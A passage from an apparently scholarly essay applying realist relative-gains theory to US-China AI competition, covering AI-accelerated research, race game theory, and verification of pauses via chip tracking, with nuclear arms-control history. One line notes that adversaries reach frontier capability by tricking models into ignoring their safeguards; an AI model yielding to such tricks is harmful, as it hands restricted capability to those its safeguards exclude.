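Some scholars think the whole debate was badly framed. Wagner's *War and the State* (2007) attacks arguments he considers invalid in the controversy over realism. According to Miller, who shares his view, one school assumed that states seek absolute gains and the other that they seek relative gains, and both treated their assumptions as descriptions of what states do. Observation could not settle the matter, because each school could fit its assumption to whatever happened. Miller credits the remedy to Powell's 1994 article, which explains a state's concern for relative gains as an effect of its security environment instead of assuming it.

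This criticism applies to much of the literature, including the looser uses of *k*. It does not apply to Powell's model, which predicts that the same state will tolerate unequal gains under some conditions and refuse them under others. Nor does it apply to Snidal's, because a state's serious rivals can be counted.

Miller and Wagner also argue, less convincingly, that all gains are relative in any dispute important enough to fight over, because the states are dividing something and whatever one gets, the other does without. Miller's example is the 1993 agreement between China and India to respect the existing line on their disputed border, in which India accepted less than it wanted. He counts this as a relative loss even if better relations followed, and calls such later benefits a dividend, separate from the gain itself.

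That reasonably describes how the land was divided, but it is a strange way to measure what the agreement was worth. If war destroys part of the prize, as in the bargaining models Miller favours, both countries gain from settling peacefully. They compete over how to divide the prize but share an interest in reaching a settlement, and a theory of cooperation needs to account for both.

### Conditions that make relative gains matter

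The conditions below draw on both the models and the cases. They depend on one another. For example, a state facing a single powerful rival may still have little to fear from that rival's gains if neither could expect to profit from a war.

- The state has few serious rivals. The number of countries in the world matters less than how much of the state's concern falls on the partner it is dealing with. A country with one overwhelming rival is close to the two-state case even if a hundred others sign the same treaty.
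- The partner can convert its gains into force. A lead in steel or computing may convert quickly, and a lead in tourism hardly at all. It also matters how much of the gain the partner is likely to spend on arms, and whether it can do so before the other side responds. How well AI meets this condition is a question about the technology that neither model can answer.
- War, or the threat of it, would be worth the cost to the partner. This requires comparing its prospects in a war with what it already holds. A gain that makes victory both likelier and cheaper is the most dangerous kind.
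- The gains last. A lead that others can copy within a year poses little danger if the partner needs three years to turn it into weapons. One that grows over time, or allows the partner to prevent others from catching up, is a reason for concern even when it starts out small.
- The relationship is hostile, or could become so before the gains have faded. Norway had little reason to fear a richer Sweden, but governments change, and a state may have to judge an agreement by the worst successor it can plausibly expect in the other capital.

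## Features of advanced AI that raise or lower the stakes of falling behind

Relative gains matter under certain conditions, and advanced AI meets some of these better than others. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows fairly clearly that civilian gains in AI can become military ones, but it is much less clear that leads in AI grow.

### One technology for the economy and the armed forces

Nuclear technology changed warfare far more than it changed the economy. The economic boost expected from nuclear energy proved marginal for both superpowers, according to *Promethean Rivalry*, a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The superpowers could therefore limit their warheads without giving up much civilian growth. In AI, however, the same advances in machine learning improve both commercial products and weapons. CNAS describes military uses from logistics to autonomous weapons,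 and adds that less advanced countries can easily adapt the tools for battle.

Software security shows how quick the conversion can be. In 2026 the American company Anthropic used its model Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. The model found more than ten thousand serious ones within weeks, according to Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, published that June. A state could use such findings to repair its own software or to attack an opponent's. If it already has a model like this, it faces hardly any of the delay that Britain counted on when it kept trading with Germany in 1914.

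Other gains from AI turn into military power slowly. Cheaper customer service makes a country richer and may eventually pay for weapons, but it doesn't help anyone break into a power station. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) treats the boundary between commercial and security AI as something states construct and fight over. American officials have tried to classify commercial fields as security matters, while European policymakers have resisted, citing the economic costs. Once a government classifies a field this way, cooperation in it becomes much harder.

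In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) expect that a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance at almost all cognitive tasks, would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would have few links to the wider economy. That may be true of a secret state programme, but it fits current practice poorly, since companies develop the most capable models and sell access to them.

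### Whether a lead compounds

A lead in AI might make further advances easier more than a lead in steel does, because AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic also gives each new model the same test, which is to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

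The models are weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic asked models to propose the next step at 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course. Mythos Preview's proposal was better than the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to rate AI's work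 carries risks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar trend, though results varied widely by type of task. The estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

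METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. According to Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR found that as of October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on tasks that are easy to measure, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that estimate from the public version. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a newsletter essay whose author works at OpenAI, reports that sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed to the redactions and to Anthropic's spending on compute, which had grown even faster. METR had considered compute and ruled it out as the cause, but outsiders cannot check how.

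AI progress can speed up without the acceleration being self-sustaining. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up with no additional researchers or chips. Their basic model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability. Higher efficiency changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and it also produces more capable AI, which helps to find it. The model adds these two effects into a total elasticity, the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. Acceleration is self-sustaining when the total elasticity is above 1.

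From the available data, they estimate that this requires each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests, to raise AI research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9 per cent since coding agents arrived. By these estimates, the loop did not sustain itself in September 2026, although it appeared to be getting stronger. METR's later finding doesn't contradict this, because a company can speed up with AI's help and still depend on a growing supply of chips. Shortages of human judgement, data or compute for experiments could also weaken the loop. The *Technical primer*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in November, says that progress could slow down as well as speed up, but warns that automated research could bring forward capabilities useful for cyber or biological attacks.

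The same elasticity determines what happens to a lead. Suppose two states have equal numbers of researchers and chips, but the leader's algorithmic efficiency is 4 and the follower's is 1. The table shows the follower's efficiency when the leader's reaches 16, assuming the total elasticity stays constant.

| Total elasticity | Follower's efficiency when the leader reaches 16 | Leader's efficiency as a multiple of the follower's |
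|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 9 |

The September estimate puts the world above the middle row, where the leader's proportional lead shrinks. Even there the absolute gap grows, from 3 to 7 in the example, so a government that judges its position by the absolute gap, as in Grieco's formula, may believe it is falling further behind. In every row, though, the follower reaches each level a fixed time after the leader. Acceleration therefore makes a six-month lead worth more but does not lengthen it. To lengthen it, the leader has to use its advantage to buy more chips than its rival or to hold the rival back.

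### A decisive advantage

Some writers expect a lead in AI to end the competition altogether. The usual term for such a lead, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines it as a lead large enough to permit "complete world domination". In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to the United States and China, writing that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". That year Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A commission that advises the US Congress on China also recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Anthropic's essay of June 2026 makes the weaker claim that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit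 the lead".

In Powell's terms, a decisive advantage raises a state's chance of winning a war almost to 1 and reduces its losses almost to nothing. Katzke and Futerman argue that the improvement in military capability would have to come very suddenly, because other states could keep up with a gradual one or interfere with it, and would have to undermine nuclear deterrence. A state that can still destroy its attacker's cities is hard to dominate, however poor its AI. The developers' 2026 measurements cover software and research, and give little indication of whether AI could locate missile submarines or disable a retaliatory strike.

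The belief in a decisive advantage can be dangerous even if it is mistaken. Katzke and Futerman argue that a nuclear-armed state that saw its rival approaching such an advantage would have reason to attack the rival's data centres and chip factories pre-emptively.

How much power the winner would gain also shapes the game that states think they are playing. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the view they oppose as a prisoner's dilemma. Racing alone is worth 4 to a state, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2, and holding back while the other races 0, because the winner would dominate the loser. They doubt that winning would bring that much power. Without it, they argue, the losers could eventually catch up and would together be too strong for the winner to dominate. If falling behind were worth 2.5 instead of 0, the game would become Chicken, and each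 state would rather lose the race than have both states race.

The value of winning also matters. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) expresses it as a multiple of the value of a kept agreement. Suppose that losing is worth nothing, the race cannot end in catastrophe, and a state that breaks the agreement has an even chance of winning. Breaking it is then worthwhile only if winning is worth more than twice as much as a kept agreement. A government that expects AI to bring a modest military edge would put the multiple well below two, while Aschenbrenner's view implies a much higher one.

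### Two leading states

CNAS calls the United States and China the two frontrunners in AI. Katzke and Futerman explain that there are few leading competitors because a superintelligence project would need data centres, chip factories and advanced laboratories that few states control. They think the United States, working with its allies, is best placed to carry out such a project, and that China is a possible competitor.

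This makes Snidal's argument about large numbers much less reassuring. If China accounted for 80 per cent of American concern about AI, the United States would value the 25-to-60 deal at 25 − 0.8 × 60, or −23, in relative terms. Other countries' participation would hardly affect the result.

CNAS concludes that even near-equality with China would be hazardous, and that the United States should extend its lead as far as it can. But China can reason the same way, and both countries cannot be ahead. The concentration of frontier development in two countries also has an advantage, because an agreement between their governments could cover most of the frontier, whereas limits on a technology that dozens of states could develop would need dozens of signatures.

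### Gains that are hard to measure

A government has little evidence for judging a rival's progress in AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that evaluation methods and data are struggling to keep up with the pace of AI. METR judged that Mythos Preview was at the upper end of what its existing tasks could measure. It also saw scores for three Anthropic models that were better than any the public had seen. If a rough estimate of a company's progress takes 11 weeks to form from inside the company, a foreign intelligence service will usually know much less.

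Uncertainty alone does not make a deal worse under Grieco's formula. Suppose A gains 25, and B's gain is equally likely to be 25 or 95. If A goes by the average of 60, it values the deal at 25 − 35*k*, just as if it knew that B would gain 60, and refuses once *k* exceeds about 0.71. If A is cautious and assumes 95, it values the deal at 25 − 70*k* and refuses once *k* exceeds about 0.36. Doubling the feared gap has the same effect here as doubling *k*, so an observer could easily mistake A's poor information for hostility.

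Rumours can have similar effects. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the mere belief that an adversary is months from a breakthrough could destabilise international relations before the breakthrough occurs. Better measurement of a rival's progress would help if the fears are exaggerated but make matters worse if they are justified.

### The rivalry coefficient

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer a formula for AI competition that closely resembles Grieco's. Most of their paper concerns the cost of checking what AI systems do, but for rivalry between states they define a state's security as

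*U* = *m* − *ψM*

Here *m* is the state's own AI capability, *M* is its rival's, and *ψ* is the rivalry coefficient, the weight the state puts on its rival's capability.

Grieco's formula, *U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), can be rearranged as (1 + *k*)*V* − *kW*. Dividing by 1 + *k* gives *V* − [*k*/(1 + *k*)]*W* and leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged, so the rivalry coefficient, *ψ*, is equivalent to *k*/(1 + *k*). A *k* of 0.5 corresponds to a *ψ* of one third, and a *k* of 1 to a *ψ* of one half. As *k* grows without limit, *ψ* approaches 1, where the competition is zero-sum. A *ψ* above 1, which has no counterpart in Grieco's formula, describes a state that would give up more than one unit of its own capability to take one unit from its rival. Catalini and colleagues require only that *ψ* be above zero.

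Grieco's payoffs can include anything a state values, whereas this formula counts only capability. In the model, safety slows growth, and the formula has no term for a catastrophe. Catalini and colleagues conclude that competing states will do the bare minimum to keep AI under control, and they call the result a prisoner's dilemma. To see whether it is one, suppose that a state that races reaches a capability of 10 and one that holds back reaches 6.

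| Outcome for a state | *ψ* = 0.5 | *ψ* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| It races while its rival holds back | 7 | 1 |
| Both hold back | 3 | −3 |
| Both race | 5 | −5 |
| It holds back while its rival races | 1 | −9 |

Racing is worth 4 more than holding back in every case, even if *ψ* is zero. So the incentive to race comes from the model's omission of the dangers of racing, not from rivalry. When *ψ* is 0.5, both states prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint, so the game is a deadlock. By the states' own valuations, it becomes a prisoner's dilemma only when *ψ* is above 1. Catalini and colleagues get their dilemma by comparing the outcome with the level of safety that would be best for the world, which the states in the model do not value.

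The coefficient determines how much a state would give up to hold its rival back. A ban on chip sales that reduced a state's capability by 1 unit and its rival's by 3 would be worth 0.5 to the state if its *ψ* were 0.5, and nothing if its *ψ* were one third.

### Copying and open release

A lead is worth less if others can copy it. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. Catalini and colleagues say that determined adversaries already reach frontier capabilities this way, and by tricking models into ignoring their safeguards. Under the formula, if a leader with a *ψ* of 0.5 advances by 10 and its rival copies 8 of that, the leader's security improves by 6 (10 − 4) instead of 10. If the rival has the same *ψ*, its security improves by 3 (8 − 5), whereas without copying it would have fallen by 5.

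Some developers release their models openly by publishing the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, so no government has exclusive use of it. Countries with more chips still benefit more, because they can run more copies. Catalini and colleagues favour open release because it lets many more researchers look for flaws and develop defences.

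Some historical evidence suggests that leads are brief. CNAS notes that America's decisive nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union did not last long. But distillation requires access to the model, so a rival cannot use it to copy one that its developer keeps for internal use. Copying also leaves the follower some distance behind. If AI progress became self-sustaining, a delay that matters little today could become serious.

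### Diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes the assumption that the state with the best AI will be the most powerful. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers change the balance of economic power through diffusion, their gradual spread across many industries. The country that adopts the technology most widely gains most, and how widely it does so depends heavily on how many ordinary engineers it trains. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in important areas of science, notably chemistry, but the United States spread machine-based manufacturing more widely and became the leading economy. In the 1980s, many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States because of its strength in electronics, but American firms adopted computers more widely and Japan did not overtake it.

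In a 2023 article, Ding and Allan Dafoe extended the argument to armed forces, using electricity as the main case. Drawing on that article, Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI spreads gradually, the state that leads in developing it would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage, because other states could keep up by developing and adopting it themselves.

Some of the 2026 evidence fits this view. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI research code, from the broad capabilities that effects on the wider economy depend on. The narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones. Anthropic expects that its models would still bring major changes as they spread through the economy, even if they stopped improving. A state slightly behind at the frontier could therefore gain a great deal by using existing models better.

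The argument has two limits. Ding's cases unfolded over decades, so they are weak evidence about a sudden jump in capability of the kind Aschenbrenner expects. Software can also spread faster than factories, and an AI system that finds flaws in a rival's networks can be dangerous before the rest of the economy has adopted it.

Diffusion does not remove the concern for relative gains, but it changes which agreements should cause it. If Ding is right, a cap on the largest training runs would reduce a state's power less than realists fear, because the state could keep spreading the use of the models it already has. Restrictions on the use of AI in industry would reduce its power more, and a government might have better reason to worry about a rival that trains more engineers than about one that builds a slightly better model.

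## Fear of cheating as an objection to limits on AI development

If a cap on AI training held back the United States and China equally and brought them equal benefits, neither would fall behind as long as both complied, so concern for relative gains would give neither a reason to refuse. Either might still refuse because the other could keep training in secret. The two problems have different remedies, since a side payment can even out an unequal bargain but would not help detect a hidden training run.

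### Breakout

Jervis argues that states are more likely to cooperate when being exploited would do them little harm and exploiting others would gain them little. When the exploitation is secret, the harm and the gain both depend on how soon the victim notices. A country that hides a tank factory for six months gains some tanks, and its rival can usually build more in reply. Hidden work on AI could matter more, because each advance builds on the last.

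Suppose two countries with equal AI capability agree to stop developing it, but one secretly continues. If capability doubles every four months, the cheater will be about 2.8 times (2^1.5) as capable as the other country after six months of undetected work. If the other country then needs two months to restart its own programme, the cheater will be four times as capable by the time that work resumes.

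| Months before the victim resumes work | Cheater's capability as a multiple of the victim's, at full speed | The same, if secrecy halves the cheater's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 8.0 | 2.8 |

The full-speed column assumes that a hidden programme advances as fast as an open one. This favours the cheater, which would have to conceal its chips, electricity and staff and could not sell what it built. The example also assumes that the two countries start level. If the cheater began six months behind, six months of secret work would only let it catch up.

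A cheater's lead in capability also does not translate directly into an equal lead in power. Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of task that a system can complete, and an army whose systems handle tasks 2.8 times as long is not 2.8 times as strong. Once the victim resumes development at the same speed as the cheater, the ratio stays at 2.8 and the cheater stays six months ahead. The danger then depends on whether the cheater can use a six-month lead to gain a lasting advantage.

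### The Baruch Plan

Fear of cheating helped to defeat the first proposal to put a decisive technology under international control. In March 1946 advisers to the US State Department concluded that inspectors alone could not stop countries from building atomic bombs, because the same mines and plants could supply both power stations and weapons. They proposed that an international authority run the dangerous mines and plants and spread them among countries. A government that seized a plant would reveal its intentions, and the others would have time to respond.

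Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. The authority would first survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of them, then take over the plants. The United States would release its technical knowledge in stages. It would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when the whole system was working and punishments for violators were in place. Baruch also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto those punishments.

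Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would ban the bomb, destroy all existing ones within three months, and work out the controls afterwards. To Moscow, Baruch's stages looked like a lasting American monopoly. The Soviet Union would open its territory and give up its chance to build a bomb at the beginning, while the United States would give up its bombs at the end, on a timetable that it and its friends could influence through their majority in the United Nations. Even then, American scientists would have experience building bombs that Soviet scientists lacked.

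The United States would not disarm first, because it would then have had to rely on a Soviet promise, with no way to inspect a closed country. The bomb also offset the large Soviet army in Europe. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

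Better terms might not have saved the plan, since Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. But any agreement that takes effect in stages leaves one side exposed during the transition. An American government might want inspectors in Chinese data centres before it halted its own laboratories, and China could object, as the Soviet Union did, that it had to open up first while its rival kept the lead. The leader in AI would also keep its trained models, chips and experienced staff throughout.

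### Inspections that reveal too much

Moscow also feared what foreign inspectors would see. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) treat this fear as the main obstacle to limiting arms. They argue that fear of cheating cannot be the whole explanation, because a state can always prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

In their model, one state can arm in secret and the other can watch it. Let *q* be the chance that a spell of secret work succeeds, *c* its cost, and *G* what success would bring the cheater compared with being caught. Let *S* be the amount the agreement saves the two sides together, all of which the watching state could offer as a reward for compliance. The cheater loses this reward if its work succeeds, because everyone then knows, or if its work fails and the other side detects it, which happens with probability *τ*. Leaving aside the discount on later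 payoffs, an agreement can hold if

(*q* + *τ*(1 − *q*)) × *S* ≥ *q* × *G* − *c*

If *q* is 0.2, *c* is 2, *S* is 40 and *G* is 100, the watching state needs a 31 per cent chance of detecting failed attempts. If the prize *G* doubles to 200, the state needs a 94 per cent chance. If the prize stays at 100 but secret work is twice as likely to succeed, the state needs a 92 per cent chance. A technology that promises a large and quick advantage therefore requires much closer monitoring.

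If inspection has no side effects, however, an agreement is always possible in the model, no matter how tempting cheating is. With perfect monitoring, the victim knows at once that its rival has started arming and can respond as it would have without a treaty, so signing does not leave it worse off. For the same to hold for AI, a country that has paused development must be able to restart as quickly as if it had never stopped.

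In practice, inspections have side effects that may help the other side plan an attack or arm more effectively, and a state will refuse inspections that would do this. Agreement then requires enough openness to catch cheating but not so much that it endangers the inspected state, and sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed access to his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and needed to question the security office that had concealed the weapons. But he lived in those palaces, and the same office protected him. Senior American officials took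 his refusals as proof that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger Iraq would have had no reason to resist even the most intrusive inspections. This goes a little too far, because Saddam planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, and permanent inspections would have stopped him. There is still strong evidence that he feared for his own safety, since most obstructed visits were to the palaces and the security office, and recordings of his meetings show officials discussing the risk.

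The agreements of the 1920s and 1930s also fit the theory. The great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open yards where spies could count them, but failed to limit aircraft and armies. Factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, and only inspectors could have told what they were making. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how few weapons it had, which might have made France stop believing British promises to defend it against Germany.

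Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, relate this problem to how easily an observer can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and if the technology is also widespread, that access will show them many things unrelated to the inspection. They classified 24 kinds of weapon and weapon platform in this way, counting some in more than one category as the technology changed.

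| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles from about 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships and most conventional weapons: many agreements, with little or no inspection |
| Military use hard to distinguish | Production of nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

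Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe describe a "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and inspections would expose military secrets. Three rounds of American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons failed under these conditions between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with it to wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. By the 1980s both armed forces also relied so heavily on satellites that the Reagan administration thought inspections would reveal too much.

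Ordinary AI fits the dead zone well because its civilian and military uses overlap. A single data centre may serve both a hospital and an air force. Inspectors checking for a forbidden training run might learn who uses the building, what the armed forces run there, and where to strike it. They might also learn how the models work. Unlike an inspector who counts missiles, one who reads a developer's training code could leave with the knowledge needed to copy its methods.

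The analogy is limited because Vaynman and Volpe's data cover weapons and the vehicles that carry them, but not enabling technologies such as electricity, which AI resembles at least as much. Katzke and Futerman agree that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they think a narrow treaty on superintelligence could escape the dead zone. A country could keep its largest training clusters separate from the computers that run its military AI, so that inspectors would see little else of value. At present, though, companies use the same chips to train models and serve customers.

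### What inspectors could check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives one of the more detailed accounts of how AI inspections might work. Scher and Thiergart, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, assume that governments want an agreement but that well-resourced states will try to cheat.

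Chips are the easiest thing to track. Inspectors could start at once by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to ensure that none leave. New chips could also report their location by answering signals from servers around the world, because the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from the server. But a state that extracted a chip's secret key could fake the chip's location.

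Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips, while one model might be trained across several modest sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. Katzke and Futerman are more confident that satellites would spot the enormous data centres that superintelligence would need, though they concede that distributed training or more efficient algorithms could change this.

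It is harder to show what a known chip is doing. A data centre could keep a log of its work, and inspectors could rerun a sample to check it. They would need to show that the unexplained computing time is too little for a forbidden run. Suppose such a run needs 1 million chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors must account for about 86 per cent of them. If ten such sites could work together, inspectors must account for nearly 99 per cent of the combined total.

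Rerunning the work also requires a data centre that both governments trust not to leak it. One alternative would limit the speed of the connections between small groups of chips, so the chips could still run models for users but could not efficiently train a large model together. Another would attach a tamper-resistant processor to each chip to check the chip's work without revealing the details. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version of this processor in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

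Inspectors would have the most trouble verifying what a model can do. Secure hardware might let one country test another's model without copying it, but the tests are immature. A cap on training compute is an imperfect substitute, because better algorithms get more capability from the same number of chips and developers can improve a model after its main training run. Scher and Thiergart think verification is probably feasible for many agreements, even at short notice, if governments are willing to grant enough access. However, most of their methods still need years of development, and realists doubt that governments would be willing to grant that access.

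### Growing compute and the time to respond

Even good monitoring may become inadequate during a long pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop developing stronger AI but keep adding chips, doubling their compute every six months. The gap in capability does not change, but a secret programme that starts later has more chips and closes the gap sooner. The follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months after one year of compliance, and 5.7 months after two.

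In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it breaks out and its rival does not respond in time, and 1 if its rival catches it and both race. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of detection in time is below about 32 per cent (0.7/2.2). As the time available shrinks, inspectors must work harder to keep the chance that high. After 18.9 months, monitoring would cost each country more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can hold until month 31.8. By then, so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that it would end before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, neither country would sign.

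Gan describes these payoffs as illustrative, so the dates matter less than the direction of change. The clock runs faster when compute grows faster. Between equally capable countries, monitoring can work only if a cheater needs a lead of about seven months to gain a decisive advantage. The model also omits the risk that inspections reveal secrets. But the clock runs only because chips accumulate, so in this model a treaty that also froze each country's stock of chips would stop it, though it would harm the civilian economy much more.

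A 32 per cent chance of detection makes cheating a poor bet, but a cautious government might object that a cheater would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. By Gan's formula, reducing that chance of success to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would require monitoring that costs about 5.2, more than three times each country's gain from cooperating.

Detection also deters cheating only if a response follows. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act even on known violations because it wants to protect the negotiations, and that it may keep observing an agreement long after the other side has stopped.

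### Accepting some risk

Katzke and Futerman reply that even far from perfect verification could be enough, because the dangers of a race make mutual restraint so much better than racing. They give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If one cheats while the other holds back, the payoffs are 2 and 0, and their argument requires the 2 to go to the cheater. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance, or about 11 per cent, that its rival will do the same.

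These payoffs make being cheated only slightly worse than a mutual race, which is hard to reconcile with Katzke and Futerman's premise that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If the payoff for being cheated were −90 instead of 0, a state would need to be 92 per cent sure that its rival would cooperate before cooperating itself.

They also expect governments to accept a fairly high risk of exposing secrets, because a treaty would be worth so much. Coe and Vaynman's condition partly supports them. In the earlier example, doubling the benefit of the agreement, *S*, from 40 to 80 cuts the required chance of detection from 31 per cent to 3 per cent, so inspectors would need much less access. But AI powerful enough to make a treaty so valuable may also increase the value of cheating, *G*. If *S* and *G* both double, the required chance of detection is 34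 per cent, slightly above the original 31. High stakes are therefore a good reason to tolerate weaker inspections only if the main danger is a disaster that would also strike the cheater.

A very large shared danger can also weaken the threat to restart the race, which deters both sides from cheating. In one version of Gan's model, a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. A leader that caught its rival cheating would then do better to keep waiting than to join the race, so the rival would have little to fear from being caught. Safety research during the pause gradually lowers this risk, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. By month 10.4, the growth of compute has made adequate monitoring too expensive, which leaves a little over four months in which the agreement could hold.

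## Why the superpowers limited nuclear weapons

From the 1960s to 2010, Washington and Moscow signed a series of agreements limiting their most destructive weapons. If realists are right about cheating and relative gains, these agreements should have been very hard to reach, because each government regarded the other as its most dangerous enemy. They were hard to reach, and the two sides argued throughout the talks over which would gain more. Realists still have to explain why the governments agreed as often as they did.

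### Unequal ceilings and the demand for equality

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I, ran from November 1969 until 26 May 1972, when President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had no end date, allowed each country only two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The Interim Agreement, meant to last five years, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles.

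The freeze left the Soviet Union with 2,358 launchers and the United States with 1,710, a Soviet advantage of 648, or 38 per cent. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the Soviet Union could keep 1,618 land-based silos and the United States 1,054. The Soviet Union could also raise its submarine launch tubes from 740 to 950, and the United States from 656 to 710, but only by scrapping an older launcher for each new one, so the totals stayed the same.

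But launchers were a poor measure of strength. *SALT Treaties* points out that the freeze left out bombers and the shorter-range American nuclear forces within reach of Soviet territory. It also left out the number of warheads on each missile. The United States was fitting its missiles with MIRVs, sets of warheads that separate in flight and strike different targets. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), an American defence of the agreement, estimated that this would give the land-based Minuteman force about 2,100 warheads instead of 1,100. Thirty-one submarines were also to carry 16 Poseidon missiles each, with about ten warheads per missile, or nearly 5,000 warheads in all. The Soviet Union did not test a MIRV until 1973.

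The alternative to the freeze also mattered. According to Russian Life (2007), the number of Soviet land-based missiles rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the talks and was growing by some 200 a year, while the United States had added no launchers since 1967. Five more years at that pace would have widened the gap from 648 to about 1,650. Lieshout thought Grieco's rule left out this comparison. An agreement that looked like a relative loss for the United States was a relative gain if the Soviet Union would otherwise have kept building. The Americans made this argument in their notes, but conceded that Moscow might not have intended to build more.

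Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who distrusted Soviet intentions, was not satisfied with the Interim Agreement. In September 1972 Congress attached his amendment to its approval of the agreement, asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union.

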